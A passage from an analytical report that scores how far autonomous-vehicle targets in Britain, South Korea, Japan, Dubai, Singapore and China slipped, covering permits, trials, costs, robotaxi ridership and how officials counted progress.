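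TfL has said it will publish guidance on how it will decide, but by October it had given no date. Kersley reports that anonymous sources had blamed TfL in the *Financial Times* for the missed spring launch. After two weeks of interviews with TfL insiders, companies and researchers, Kersley concluded that disputes within TfL, the limits of the technology and politics at City Hall had all contributed. TfL could not block a formal application by ignoring it, but a company that risks outright refusal has good reason to wait for the criteria.

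Ministers could also have more rules to write and consult on before the end of 2027 if they agree to give London more control. The London Assembly's committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself and limit fleet sizes once the full regulations take effect, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, has also asked for more powers. In June, the transport department had no plans to change the roles.

### Was the delay for safety?

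The department's explanation has changed over the years. When it missed the 2021 date, it said the technology was not ready for Britain's complex roads and denied that regulation was the obstacle. The claim about technology is plausible, as very few companies anywhere were running cars without a person on board at the time. The denial about regulation is hard to accept, because the target was for cars without a human operator and the department's own code of practice said the law required one.

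Ministers have since put more weight on safety. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, a statement to Parliament, transport minister Lightwood (2026) called safety "the government's highest priority" and promised independent assessment before any service could start. The president of the AA, a motoring organisation, made a similar argument after the 2021 deadline was missed. He told Transport Network that missing over-optimistic targets was perhaps pragmatic, because the safety of people in the cars had to come first.

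Companies replied that they were waiting for the government. Oxa, a British developer, had been asking for faster regulation since 2024. Uber pointed out in June 2025 that its partners already provided tens of thousands of driverless trips a month in other countries, and Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities.

The government's actions suggest that safety did not require the whole delay. A month after announcing the 2027 date, it brought small pilots forward by a year, using a law that had existed since 2018. If that law is good enough for a small fleet in 2026, ministers could probably have written permit rules around it sooner. They may still be right to insist on a full standard before allowing large fleets.

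Driverless trips in Phoenix or San Francisco are good evidence that the technology works there, but the London Assembly's committee was not convinced that American safety results would apply on London's streets. It heard of hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and poor coordination with emergency services. San Francisco's former transport director also questioned the operators' safety claims.

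The permit scheme was a fairer test of who was ready. In *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, Khastgir (2026), an engineering professor at Warwick, said the regulations provided a "clear legal route" for commercial services. Nearly four months after that route opened, nobody had completed the first stage in London. TfL's missing guidance may partly explain this. But national agencies, not TfL, judge whether a vehicle can drive itself, so the companies may have had more left to prove than their statements implied.

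### South Korea: rules without a car

In 2015, the South Korean government set a goal of having Level 3 cars on the market by 2020. Its transport ministry then issued safety rules that allowed manufacturers to sell such cars from July 2020. Unlike Britain, South Korea therefore had rules in place by its deadline, at least for cars that still need a driver some of the time. But no manufacturer put one on sale that year.

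In September 2022, the ministry published new target dates: Level 3 cars by the end of that year, self-driving buses and taxis by 2025, and Level 4 cars by 2027. The first date was just over three months away, and meeting it depended largely on Hyundai. The company had been planning a Level 3 motorway system for its luxury saloon, the Genesis G90, but postponed the system.

There is no clear evidence that Hyundai ever sold the system. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company's "Level 2++" personal cars would not arrive until 2028. "Level 2++" is a marketing term for advanced driver assistance that falls short of Level 3. If Hyundai will not sell even these cars until 2028, it probably has no Level 3 model on sale now.

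If no other manufacturer has sold one in South Korea, the 2015 target has a slip ratio of at least 2.0, close to that of Britain's 2017 target. The ratio for the 2022 promise would be about 15, because the ministry had allowed so little time. That target was missed because officials were relying on a single product, which Hyundai postponed. Short deadlines are normally a good sign, since officials can see what is nearly finished.

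The 2025 target for buses and taxis has gone better, but only if vehicles with staff on board count. *Bus, taxi workers feel vulnerable over self-driving future* (Jung, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Seoul planned to keep safety drivers and monitoring staff on its self-driving buses while the system developed. The city also aims to have 500 Level 4 buses on regular routes by 2030. Lee (2026), in *Seoul prepares for driverless future with 500 autonomous buses by 2030*, reports that Hyundai will develop and test the vehicles in 2027 and 2028 before commercial service begins. If these are the country's first buses without a driver, the slip ratio for the bus part of the national target will be at least 1.9.

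Driverless taxis are also at an early stage. Kakao Mobility, which runs South Korea's main taxi app, has been testing its own self-driving system in Seoul's Gangnam district since March 2026 and had collected 13,000 kilometres of driving data by September (Nam, 2026, *Kakao Mobility honing self-driving tech to bring robotaxi to everyday use*). Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, plans to bring in 200 Level 4 taxis by 2028, starting with ten for certification (Lee, 2026, *Pony.ai to bring 200 Level 4 robotaxis to Korea by 2028*).

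The government's largest project is in the south-western city of Gwangju. The transport ministry planned to have the first car on the road on 30 November 2026, 120 by the end of the year and 200 by January, according to *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (Ko, 2026). All will carry safety drivers until at least the middle of 2027. On 2 December, the government announced that it would expand from one test city to as many as six in 2027, according to *S. Korea unveils plan to boost EV, autonomous driving competitiveness* (Xinhua, 2026).

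The ministry will have at most six months between the earliest date for removing safety drivers from the Gwangju trials and its deadline for Level 4 cars at the end of 2027. It looks very unlikely that ordinary buyers will be able to get a Level 4 car by then, given Hyundai's timetable for much simpler systems. A small taxi service without safety drivers is more plausible. Officials could also cite the Gwangju fleet as meeting the deadline if its cars are designed for Level 4, even with safety drivers on board.

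## Japan: driverless services in 50 places by March 2026

Japan had both the rules and a working driverless service by May 2023, almost three years before its main deadline, while South Korea had only the rules in time and Britain had neither. But by the end of March 2026, Japan had driverless services in about ten places, short of its target of 50. The cabinet had already approved a far larger target for 2030.

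### How 40 places became 50

The target began with RoAD to the L4, a project that Japan's economy ministry (METI) and transport ministry (MLIT) launched in June 2021. Their summary of the project plan, *自動運転レベル４等先進モビリティサービス研究開発・社会実装プロジェクト（RoAD to the L4）研究開発・社会実装計画 (概要)* (2021), set two goals. The first was to start a Level 4 service with only remote monitoring in a limited area around fiscal 2022. The second was to have services in at least 40 places, with a variety of vehicles and surroundings, by fiscal 2025, which ended on 31 March 2026.

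In early 2022, a working group under METI still had to decide what conditions the 40 places must meet to count. The level of automation was clearer, because ministry slides by Fukunaga specified driverless services at Level 4.

In December 2022, the cabinet adopted a regional digitalisation strategy with a target of driverless services in about 50 places by around fiscal 2025. METI (2023) then changed its own target to match. The cabinet also wanted at least 100 places by fiscal 2027. Japan had no Level 4 service when ministers chose these numbers, and its permit system for driverless operation on public roads did not start until April 2023.

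The first driverless service opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. The 2021 plan's deadline for this first step was the end of fiscal 2022, less than two months earlier, so the slip ratio is about 1.1. In an older national road map, which Osaka Prefecture reproduces, the government had expected such a service by 2020. The slip ratio for that date is 1.9, measured from the road map's publication in June 2018.

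In July 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida added an earlier deadline of March 2025. He promised year-round automated services on at least 25 public-road routes by then, with Level 4 vehicles on about ten routes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Boost Driverless Transportation Services* (2024).

### One place, then eight, then about a dozen

Eiheiji was still the only place with a Level 4 service in October 2023. The second service started in June 2024 inside a business complex near Tokyo's Haneda airport, according to ministry slides that the software company FORUM8 has published. Most of the growth came over the following year.

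| Date | Level 4 services |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 place |
| June 2024 | 2 places |
| May 2025 | 8 places |
| November 2025 | 9 places |
| May 2026 | 12 permits issued since 2023, covering 11 places |

The last row comes from the Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's annual plan for transport technology. The 12 permits include two for the city of Shiojiri. The neighbouring municipalities of Tome and Minamisanriku share one permit and count here as one place. The total is cumulative, so it includes a bus at the Osaka Expo, which closed in October 2025.

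There is no official count for 31 March 2026, but the number should be between the nine counted in November and the 11 counted in May. The November count may be slightly too high. MLIT included Kashiwa, near Tokyo, in its November list, but the Digital Agency reports that a project there obtained its permit in December and began Level 4 operation using traffic-signal data in January. The ministry may have been counting an earlier, more limited run.

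Kishida's promise of Level 4 services in ten places, set only eight months before its deadline, came closer to being met than the 50-place target. Japan had eight such places by May 2025, an attainment ratio of at most 0.8. It passed ten some time between November 2025 and May 2026, so the slip ratio is between 2.0 and 2.8. The promise of 25 year-round routes is harder to score, because those services could keep a driver and later government papers give figures for trials and Level 4 places instead.

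### Golf carts, a busway and a city loop

The services vary greatly in usefulness. Eiheiji's vehicles are seven-seat golf carts that follow a 2 km course at up to 12 km/h, according to The Star's *Autonomous driving remains a distant reality in Japan*. Nobody needs to be on board, and one person in a control room watches three carts. At Haneda, Taki and Kamishihoro, the vehicles are small shuttles without a steering wheel.

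In Hitachi, north-east of Tokyo, a mid-sized bus has run in regular service on Japan's longest Level 4 route, along a busway that crosses public roads. During fiscal 2025 it carried a supervisor. Japanese law allows the person responsible to be either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post, and the project was still developing and testing a remotely monitored version that year.

Matsuyama, a city on the island of Shikoku, started Japan's first Level 4 route bus in December 2024, according to ministry slides for a symposium at JTTRI, a transport research institute. The operator next planned to automate a more ordinary bus route, an existing 7.4 km loop past the main railway station, a hospital and the city hall, using an 11-passenger bus with a top speed of 40 km/h. In December 2025, MLIT expected the loop to reach Level 4 in January 2026.

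Far more places have had automated vehicles with a driver. By May 2025, over 100 areas had held trials, according to a government paper on speeding up commercial use. In fiscal 2025, more than 60 places ran trials with buses, trucks or cars. Many were short. In the city of Fukui, for example, the local plan for 2026 had one bus making five trips a day around a 6.1 km loop for four weeks. Each trip would take 40 minutes, at an average of about 9 km/h. The project's budget for the year was ¥82 million.

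A few services with drivers are more substantial. The bus between Komatsu's railway station and its airport has run year-round and charged fares since March 2024. Komatsu City (2025) reports that the bus drove itself for more than 90% of the route on the last day of testing before the service opened. The service opened at Level 2, and the city planned to reach Level 4 in fiscal 2026.

### Scoring the target

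On the strict reading, which counts only Level 4 places, Japan had nine to 11 of the 50 by the deadline, an attainment ratio of 0.18 to 0.22. Against the original target of 40 places, the ratio is 0.23 to 0.28. Excluding the Expo bus, which had stopped running, would lower each figure slightly.

Counting trials with drivers toward the target is hard to defend, because officials promised driverless services. The official English wording in METI's *Launch of Level 4 System Mobility Acceleration Committee* (2023) was "driverless automated driving services in about 50 locations". The government also did not treat trials as success. In July 2026, it acknowledged that many projects were still experiments and that full commercial operation was not yet in sight. If trials with drivers did count, the 60 or more places in fiscal 2025 would give a ratio above 1.2, and the target would have been met.

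Japan has not yet met the strict target. The slip ratio is just above 1 because the deadline was recent, so the attainment ratio is the better measure for now. Japan added four permits in the year to May 2026. At that pace it would reach 50 in about 2035, although carmakers' plans to mass-produce suitable vehicles from fiscal 2027 could make growth much faster.

### Why the trials stayed trials

Officials mention cost most often. Medium and large automated buses cost about ¥110 million each, compared with ¥20–30 million for an ordinary route bus, according to the finance ministry's June 2025 budget review. Software and other expenses brought the average project cost to about ¥150 million per bus.

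Running the buses is expensive too. In March 2024, METI estimated the annual cost of one vehicle in 2025, with a safety operator on board, at ¥32.2 million. The estimate is in METI's *モビリティDX検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装WG RoAD to the L4プロジェクト推進委員会 合同会議 事務局資料* (2024), papers for a committee meeting. The same papers assume the following fare income:

¥250 × 11 passengers per trip × 15 trips a day × 365 days = ¥15.1 million a year

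Fares would therefore cover less than half the cost. Removing the safety operator would save ¥6.7 million, but the remaining ¥25.5 million would still far exceed the bus's income. METI hoped to cut the cost to ¥12.6 million by 2035, mainly through cheaper vehicles and software and by having one remote supervisor watch ten vehicles. On these figures, a local government that reached Level 4 by the deadline would have taken on a permanent loss. Even the assumed income was optimistic for the time, since over 90% of local governments in the finance ministry's survey charged no fares.

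Approvals were also slow, taking about 11 months, and in 2024 the government set out to cut this to two. The wait delayed individual services but cannot explain most of the shortfall, because a project ready to apply in early 2025 could have waited the full 11 months and still opened on time.

Traffic law caused some difficulties that better software could not solve. Tier IV, a Japanese developer, described one to a government panel in May 2026, according to the minutes (Cabinet Office, *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録*, 2026). Near Shiojiri station, a vehicle has to turn left and then almost immediately turn right. The law requires drivers to keep to the left edge of the road during the first turn, so Tier IV's vehicle must then change lanes twice in a short distance. Local drivers turn directly into the second lane and do not expect the legal manoeuvre. Police officials insisted that automated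 vehicles must obey the same law as everyone else, but had answered about 80 questions from developers on how to interpret it.

The vehicles also had trouble driving without human help. The Digital Agency interviewed 13 areas the government had chosen in March 2026 for concentrated support. In many of them, a person still had to take over in station forecourts, on right turns across oncoming traffic, or when the vehicle met parked cars and bicycles. A single difficult junction can prevent Level 4 operation over the whole route. Weak mobile reception was also an obstacle, because an operator with no staff on board needs a reliable video link.

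### Paying for results instead of trials

The subsidy scheme also gave local governments little reason to finish. The number of recipients rose from nine in fiscal 2022 to 94 in fiscal 2024, and the national government paid almost the entire cost. The finance ministry found that some of them were testing vehicles on trips of only 200 metres. It also asked what would happen to existing staffed services once automation was ready:

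| Plan for the staffed service | Trial routes |
|---|---|
| Replace it | 27 |
| Keep it, or run the automated bus on a new route | 7 |
| Undecided | 87 |
| No plan to introduce automated driving | 10 |

On two-thirds of the routes, the local government had made no decision about introducing a service, and on ten it was running a subsidised trial of a service it did not intend to introduce. These answers suggest that many of the hundred trial areas were never close to being among the 50 places. A forecaster who used the number of trials to predict the number of services would have greatly overestimated it.

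The finance ministry recommended that subsidy recipients set milestones and that the government report publicly whether they met them. MLIT accepted most of this, according to the follow-up to the review. From fiscal 2026, local governments must publish a plan for reaching Level 4, and the route should normally replace an existing staffed one. The subsidy covers four-fifths of eligible costs, up to ¥200 million for most projects and ¥400 million for the most promising. Recipients must repay part of the grant if they miss their fiscal 2027 deadline for Level 4.

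The number of awards then fell from 67 in fiscal 2025 to 37 in fiscal 2026. The repayment rule probably deterred some applicants that only wanted a trial. But MLIT had also raised the maximum grants, doubling the limit for most projects, so the same budget would support fewer awards.

The repayment rule gives councils a reason to choose routes that a vehicle can complete, and the requirement to replace a staffed service should stop them from choosing a pointless 200-metre route. The rule is less suited to failures that councils can't control, such as faults in a supplier's software or slow police permits, and cautious councils may decide not to apply. Nobody will know how strictly MLIT enforces the rule until after March 2028.

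### Larger targets before the first result

The target of 100 places by fiscal 2027 is still in force, and the government repeated it in June 2025, when eight places had Level 4 services. If all 37 projects funded in 2026 succeed and all are in new places, Japan will have 48, including the closed Expo site. The other 52 would have to come from projects without this year's subsidy or from a new round of awards with about a year to run. Tier IV told the May panel that it planned to introduce Level 4 in several dozen areas from 2027, though some of these are probably among the 37. Other schedules already run past the deadline. Kobe, which is working with Nissan, expects to apply for its operating permit in November 2028.

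Driverless taxis have a separate target date. In June 2024, the digital minister, Taro Kono, presented a road map for introducing them by fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *自動運転導入へ工程表 26年度までにロボタクシー実現* (2024). News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reports that the taxi app GO, Waymo and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu aim to start Japan's first commercial driverless taxi service in Tokyo during 2027, but that their test cars still had drivers in September 2026. The service would have to open by 31 March 2027, when fiscal 2026 ends, to meet Kono's target.

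On 16 January 2026, ten weeks before the deadline for driverless services in 50 places, the cabinet approved the target of 10,000 vehicles by fiscal 2030. An illustrative chart from MLIT shows the fleet growing from 10 vehicles in fiscal 2025 to about 1,000 in fiscal 2027. The fleet would then have to grow about tenfold in three years to meet the target.

The new target also counts vehicles instead of places, so a large taxi fleet in Tokyo could contribute hundreds of vehicles but only one place. Counting vehicles may be a better measure of how much driving the technology does, but the target no longer shows whether rural towns short of bus drivers are getting a service, which was one of the original reasons for the programme.

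The new target is also worded more loosely, referring only to "automated driving service vehicles", whereas the targets for 50 and 100 places specified driverless services. MLIT's starting figure of 10 suggests that the ministry means Level 4 vehicles, since many more automated vehicles were running with drivers. A later government could still count supervised vehicles, especially as the ministry is also promoting advanced Level 2 systems for buses and taxis.

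When the government published its mobility plan in July 2026, almost four months after the deadline, it reported the 12 permits and repeated the goal of 10,000 vehicles. It did not compare the permits with the 50 places it had promised.

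## Dubai and Singapore: city targets for driverless trips and buses

Japan's target specified driverless services in a set number of places, so officials could count little else toward it. Dubai's target is for a share of all trips in the city to be driverless, and its driverless metro already provided more than a third of that share when the ruler announced the target. Singapore set a year for driverless services in three districts, but none had a public service until more than three years after the deadline.

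### A quarter of all trips by 2030

On 25 April 2016, Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, launched a strategy to make 25 percent of all transportation trips driverless by 2030. The target covers "various means of transportation", according to the Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves Dubai strategy for smart self-driving transport* (2016).

The Dubai Metro, which opened in 2009, was already driverless. Mattar Al Tayer, the head of the city's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), said the metro accounted for 8.8% of journeys in 2016, according to RTA's *Dubai on track to achieve driverless mobility by 2030* (2017). He expected the metro to reach 12.2% by 2030 and driverless buses to carry another 6.4%. Taxis, boats and private cars would have to supply only the remaining 6.4%.

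RTA's detailed plan, *Dubai Self-Driving Transport Strategy & Roadmap*, also counts metro trips as driverless. It projects that the driverless share of trips will rise from 9.4% in 2019 to 25% in 2030, and estimates that the metro already served about 9% of trips. The roadmap suggests that Dubai could reach the target faster by attracting more people to the metro and other public transport.

This explains how Al Tayer could report a driverless share of 9.4% in February 2024, two years before Dubai had a driverless taxi service. Economy Middle East reports that the city was then testing only five self-driving cars, each with a safety driver, so the metro must have accounted for nearly all of that share. The figure also matches the plan's number for 2019, so Al Tayer may have been repeating an old projection.

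Officials counted the metro toward the target, which the 2016 wording allows. But "converting" a trip suggests that it had a driver before, and metro trips did not. Dubai promised an increase of 16.2 percentage points, from 8.8% to 25%, and a fairer test is how much of that increase it has achieved.

### From 9.4% to 20.4% in 19 months

In September 2025, officials told Dubai's crown prince that the driverless share had reached 20.4%, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates Dubai World Self-Driving Transport Exhibition*. If that figure is right, Dubai had achieved 72% of the promised increase in 64% of the time. The officials also presented a new target of 36% by 2040.

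Growth in metro use cannot explain the jump. *Dubai's self-driving transport strategy* (Geray, 2026), a case study for a United Nations programme, reports that the metro carried 275.4 million riders in 2024, only 6% more than in 2023. The metro carried 136.5 million in the first half of 2026, about the same annual rate. Driverless taxis cannot explain the jump either, because the public could not yet book one in September 2025.

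Figures in RTA's *348 Million Public Transport, Shared Mobility and Taxi Riders* (2026) allow a rough check. Public transport and shared mobility, which includes app-based cars and on-demand buses, made up 22.3% of all trips in 2025. In the first half of 2026 these services carried 259.2 million riders, including the metro's 136.5 million. The metro's share of all trips is therefore roughly:

22.3% × 136.5 ÷ 259.2 = 11.7%

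This estimate combines data from two years and counts some journeys twice, because a passenger who changes from a bus to the metro is recorded as two riders. It would fall to about 9% if the authority's 22.3% includes taxis. Both results are far below 20.4%. To reach that figure, officials would have to count nearly every trip by public transport or shared mobility as driverless, although almost half of the riders do not use the metro. They may have changed the total they divide by or started to count partly automated vehicles, but they did not publish a method with the figure.

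If the metro's share is 11.7%, Dubai has achieved about 3 percentage points of the promised 16.2-point increase, or 18%, with more than 70% of the time gone. How officials count driverless trips may affect whether they can announce 25% in 2030 more than how many driverless vehicles they add.

### Fifty taxi trips a day

In August 2026, Dubai had 144 robotaxis, 48 of them in operation. They were completing about 50 trips a day and had made 7,613 since launch, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 m km, 97% satisfaction*. The table compares these trips with the city's average daily ridership in the first half of the year.

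| Service | Daily use | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | About 50 trips | 0.003% |
| Metro | 754,000 riders | 39.2% |
| Robotaxis and metro together | 754,000 riders | 39.2% |
| All public transport, shared mobility and taxis | 1.92 million riders | 100% |

Averaged over the day, the metro carries 50 people about every six seconds. Even with four passengers on every robotaxi trip, the share would be 0.01%.

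Each active robotaxi made about one passenger trip a day. The fleet had driven more than 4 million km, over 500 km per passenger trip, so nearly all of its driving must have been testing or running empty. If the 7,613 trips were counted from the start of commercial service at the end of March, they also averaged about 50 a day, and use had hardly grown.

The shares in the table are not comparable with the 25% target because their total leaves out private cars. The authority's figures imply that people in Dubai make about 6.4 million trips a day by all means of transport. The Chinese company Baidu plans to expand its Dubai fleet to more than 1,000 robotaxis in the coming years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches official operations of driverless taxi service in Dubai*. If 1,000 cars each made 20 trips a day, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the driverless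 share of all trips.

### Dubai's shorter deadlines

Dubai has also set nearer dates for particular services. These are easier to score, because the metro cannot count towards them.

| Promise | Announced | Deadline | Result | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxis open to the public | February 2024 | End of 2024 | December 2025 with a driver on board, April 2026 without | 2.1 or 2.4 |
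| Commercial taxis without a driver | September 2025 | End of 2026 | April 2026 | 0.4 |
| Passenger air taxis | February 2024 | End of 2026 | Now planned for April to June 2027 | 1.1 to 1.2 if the new date holds |

The promise for 2024 relied on Cruise, an American developer that planned to bring up to 4,000 self-driving vehicles to Dubai by 2030. The five cars being tested in early 2024 were Chevrolet Bolts, the model Cruise used. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. South Korea's Level 3 target also depended on one company's product, but Dubai could bring in other suppliers. The authority made agreements with three Chinese developers, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai, and had cars from all three on the city's roads by September 2025.

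Officials then set dates they could meet. WeRide's cars opened to the public in December 2025 with a specialist driver on board, and the authority promised a fully driverless service in "early 2026", according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Launches Pilot Autonomous Robotaxi Service in Collaboration with WeRide and Uber*. Commercial operations began in two coastal districts at the end of March. Gulf News' *Dubai Taxi launches driverless rides after RTA rollout* reports that Baidu and the Dubai Taxi Company announced fully driverless rides a day later. By July a ride cost 5 dirhams, or about $1.40, according to Hashmi's *How to try Dubai's new driverless taxi for Dh5*. Passengers pay and nobody sits at the wheel, so the service is both commercial and driverless, as promised.

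The first phase was supposed to include 100 taxis. The total fleet exceeded that number, but only 48 taxis were in active operation in August. The government's figures don't separate driverless trips from those with a safety driver.

The technology was much more mature than when Dubai first worked with Cruise. Baidu's robotaxis had made more than 10 million trips in other cities, so the authority needed to adapt a working service to local roads and approve it. Al Tayer gave more credit to the government. "The secret of Dubai's success is decision-making, not technology", he said, according to Kumar in *80% complete*. Quick decisions probably helped, because one authority plans the city's transport, signs the contracts and oversees the trials, though the same authority had missed its 2024 date.

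The air taxis show how far that control extends. In February 2024, the authority agreed with the American manufacturer Joby Aviation and the landing-site developer Skyports to start flights by 2026. Two years later, Al Tayer said the project was 70 to 80% complete and would launch by the end of the year. The authority repeated that date in August. In November, an official moved the launch to the second quarter of 2027 and said testing would begin around the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dubai Sets Provisional Q2 2027 Target for Air-Taxi Service* (2026). *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026) reports that the service will start with two aircraft.

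Two of the four planned landing sites are ready, including both ends of the first route. Joby still needs certification for its aircraft and permission to operate (Browning, 2026, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*). Dubai's authority has said that flights could begin before American certification is complete, but the national aviation regulator must first assess the aircraft against its own rules. Because the project depends on outside safety approval, its opening date can remain uncertain even when 80% of the work is complete.

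Dubai had an even earlier plan for flying taxis. In February 2017, Al Tayer said that his authority would "spare no effort" to launch a self-flying passenger drone from the Chinese company EHang that July. No passenger service followed. If this counts as a target, its slip ratio is above 20, measured against an original wait of less than six months. Joby's aircraft, unlike EHang's, carries a pilot, so its flights will not add to the driverless share of trips.

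### Three districts in Singapore

On 22 November 2017, Singapore's transport minister, Khaw Boon Wan, announced a plan to introduce self-driving buses in Punggol, Tengah and the Jurong Innovation District from 2022. Scheduled driverless buses would run alongside buses with drivers outside peak hours, and passengers could summon smaller driverless shuttles, according to Land Transport Guru, a Singapore transport website.

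Singapore had prepared more thoroughly than many governments that set such deadlines. It had opened a test circuit in 2016, and several companies and universities were developing vehicles. But ST Engineering, a local company working with the government on two 40-seat buses, expected road trials to start in mid-2020 and last three and a half years. The trials would therefore have ended about a year after the first services were due to open.

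The pandemic then interrupted some of the work. In April 2020, the operator of a self-driving shuttle at the National University of Singapore stopped carrying passengers and never resumed public rides. ST Engineering ran a four-month public trial on Jurong Island in 2021, but gave up developing autonomous buses in late 2022. The deadline passed without a public service in any of the three districts, and ministers do not seem to have explained why.

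In September 2025, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) announced a new plan with a much shorter horizon. It would run three shuttle routes in Punggol and open the first to the public by the second quarter of 2026. The LTA opened two of them on 1 April 2026, which gives this promise a slip ratio of 0.7.

### The Punggol shuttles

The routes are 10 to 12 km loops that connect housing estates with places such as a clinic, a market and a railway station. According to LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025), a full loop takes 35 to 55 minutes and the vehicles have five to eight seats. LTA expected the direct connections to save residents up to 15 minutes on some journeys.

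Grab, a ride-hailing company, runs two routes with WeRide's technology. ComfortDelGro, a taxi and bus operator, runs the other with Pony.ai's technology and opened it to the public on 22 June, according to *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* (Wong, 2026). *Punggol's second autonomous shuttle draws hundreds of bookings on launch day* (Anand, 2026) reports that the service began with only three stops and that ComfortDelGro planned to introduce a longer route later.

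Every shuttle has a safety operator. In June 2025, the government intended to carry passengers without one if the trial went well, but by September LTA planned to keep operators on board "at all times", even after passengers started paying.

The start of paid service has already slipped. In March 2026, LTA expected to charge a flat fare of 4 Singapore dollars from the middle of the year, according to its *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026). In July it decided to keep the fixed routes free and charge only for a new on-demand service, which will take passengers directly between stops of their choice. Grab planned to open this service gradually to the public in the last quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). In early November, the shuttles were still giving free trial rides.

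On a lenient reading, a supervised shuttle in one of the three districts meets the target. The government allowed 5.1 years from the 2017 announcement to the end of 2022, but the first public rides came 8.4 years after the announcement, a slip ratio of 1.6. The strict reading requires driverless services in all three districts. None had one by early December 2026, so the ratio is at least 1.8.

A separate pilot will put autonomous buses on two existing public bus services, the 400 in Marina Bay and the 191 in one-north, a business district. The government planned to start it in mid-2026, but the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Automated & autonomous vehicles* now gives the end of 2026. The pilot will not help meet the 2017 target, because neither route serves the districts named in that target. These buses will also begin with a safety driver, and LTA intends to replace the driver with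 a remote operator after a period of monitoring.

### Singapore's reasons for waiting

Officials have mostly cited safety. LTA requires each vehicle to pass a closed-circuit test, learn its route without passengers, and then carry invited residents before the public can ride. The acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, said that shuttles would go to Tengah only "when Punggol gives us this confidence". Waiting is a sensible way to limit risk, but it means a delay in Punggol will also delay Tengah. The 2017 plan had all three districts starting from the same year.

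An incident on 5 November 2026 gave some support to the cautious approach. A Grab shuttle startled a schoolgirl by turning left across a pedestrian crossing as she stepped out on a green light. The crossing had been clear when the shuttle began its turn, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026), and some people commenting online thought a human driver might have done the same. Grab, WeRide and LTA are reviewing the incident. One near miss is weak evidence about the shuttles' overall safety, but it happened with a safety operator on board.

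LTA said instead that it postponed fares so it could improve the service first. In a survey of about 900 riders, almost 60% wanted to choose where they got on and off, and around 40% wanted more direct routes, according to LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026). Only about 270 of the respondents lived in Punggol, which suggests that many riders had come to try the technology. Officials may also have been reluctant to charge 4 dollars because doing so would have shown how many residents found the shuttles useful.

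Technology does not seem to be the only obstacle to removing the safety operators. In July 2025, Singapore approved a WeRide bus to run without a safety officer at Resorts World Sentosa. Punggol's public roads are more demanding than a resort's, but the approval shows that the rules allow such services. WeRide and Pony.ai also supply Dubai, so the difference in the two cities' progress partly reflects how much risk their authorities will accept.

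### A loose target and a precise one

Singapore's 2017 plan specified driverless buses and shuttles in three named districts, so anyone could see in January 2023 that the government had missed the target. If the plan hadn't named districts, officials could have counted the Sentosa bus, and the slip ratio would have stopped at 1.5 instead of being at least 1.8 and still rising. If the plan had promised "driverless trips" in Punggol, the driverless light railway that has served the district since 2005 would already have met the target.

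Dubai's wording makes failure much harder to detect. To check the result, an outsider needs the total number of trips in the city, the metro's share of them and the government's method of counting, and the government has not explained how it arrived at 20.4%. The target still has some value for planning, because it encourages the authority to extend the metro, which has carried far more people without drivers than any robotaxi fleet is likely to carry by 2030. But a reader would probably take the target as a sign of when driverless road vehicles will be common, and it is a poor guide to that.

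A precise target does not necessarily speed up progress. Dubai has paid taxis with nobody at the wheel, while Punggol's shuttles are free and have staff on board. The shuttles have still attracted more people so far. More than 11,500 different people had ridden in them by 12 July 2026, whereas Dubai's robotaxis had made only 7,613 trips by August. Grab plans to expand its fleet from 10 vehicles to 50 and is considering services beyond Punggol, according to CNA's *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50* (2026).

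## China: driver assistance in half of new cars

In 2020, Chinese planners set a single target for Level 2 and Level 3 cars, and carmakers passed it with Level 2 alone. Like Dubai's target, it combined something easy with something hard. Dubai's officials could get more than a third of the way to theirs with a metro that already ran without drivers. The Chinese government had missed an earlier target for much the same cars, and planners have since lowered their hopes for Level 4.

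### Half of new cars by 2020

On 5 January 2018, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, released a draft strategy for smart cars. The agency expected cars with partly or fully autonomous functions to make up half of new vehicle sales by 2020 (Li 2018, *Smart car target set at 50% of new sales by 2020*). The public had until 20 January to comment, according to USITO's *NDRC Releases Intelligent Vehicle Innovation and Development Strategy*. As a draft, the strategy was a weaker commitment than an adopted plan, although S&P Global Mobility later called it a "mandate".

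SAE International calls Level 2 "partial" automation, so the target most naturally means Level 2 and above. *China Wants Self-Driving Tech in Half of New Cars by 2025* (Nikkei Asian Review, 2020) cites Chinese media reports that about 10% of new vehicles sold in the first half of 2020 had Level 2 functions. The industry ministry's figure for the whole year is 16.2%, but it covers only passenger cars. Measured against the 50% target, these figures give an attainment ratio of 0.2 or 0.32.

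The draft's target of half of new cars by 2020 also clashed with another official goal. In 2017, within about a year of the draft, China had called for Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles to reach 25% of new sales by 2025. This conflict was good reason to doubt the more ambitious target.

A later strategy from the commission and other agencies moved the date for mass-producing Level 3 cars from 2020 to 2025. S&P Global Mobility attributes the delay to the difficulty of making such cars safe for public use.

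### The roadmap of November 2020

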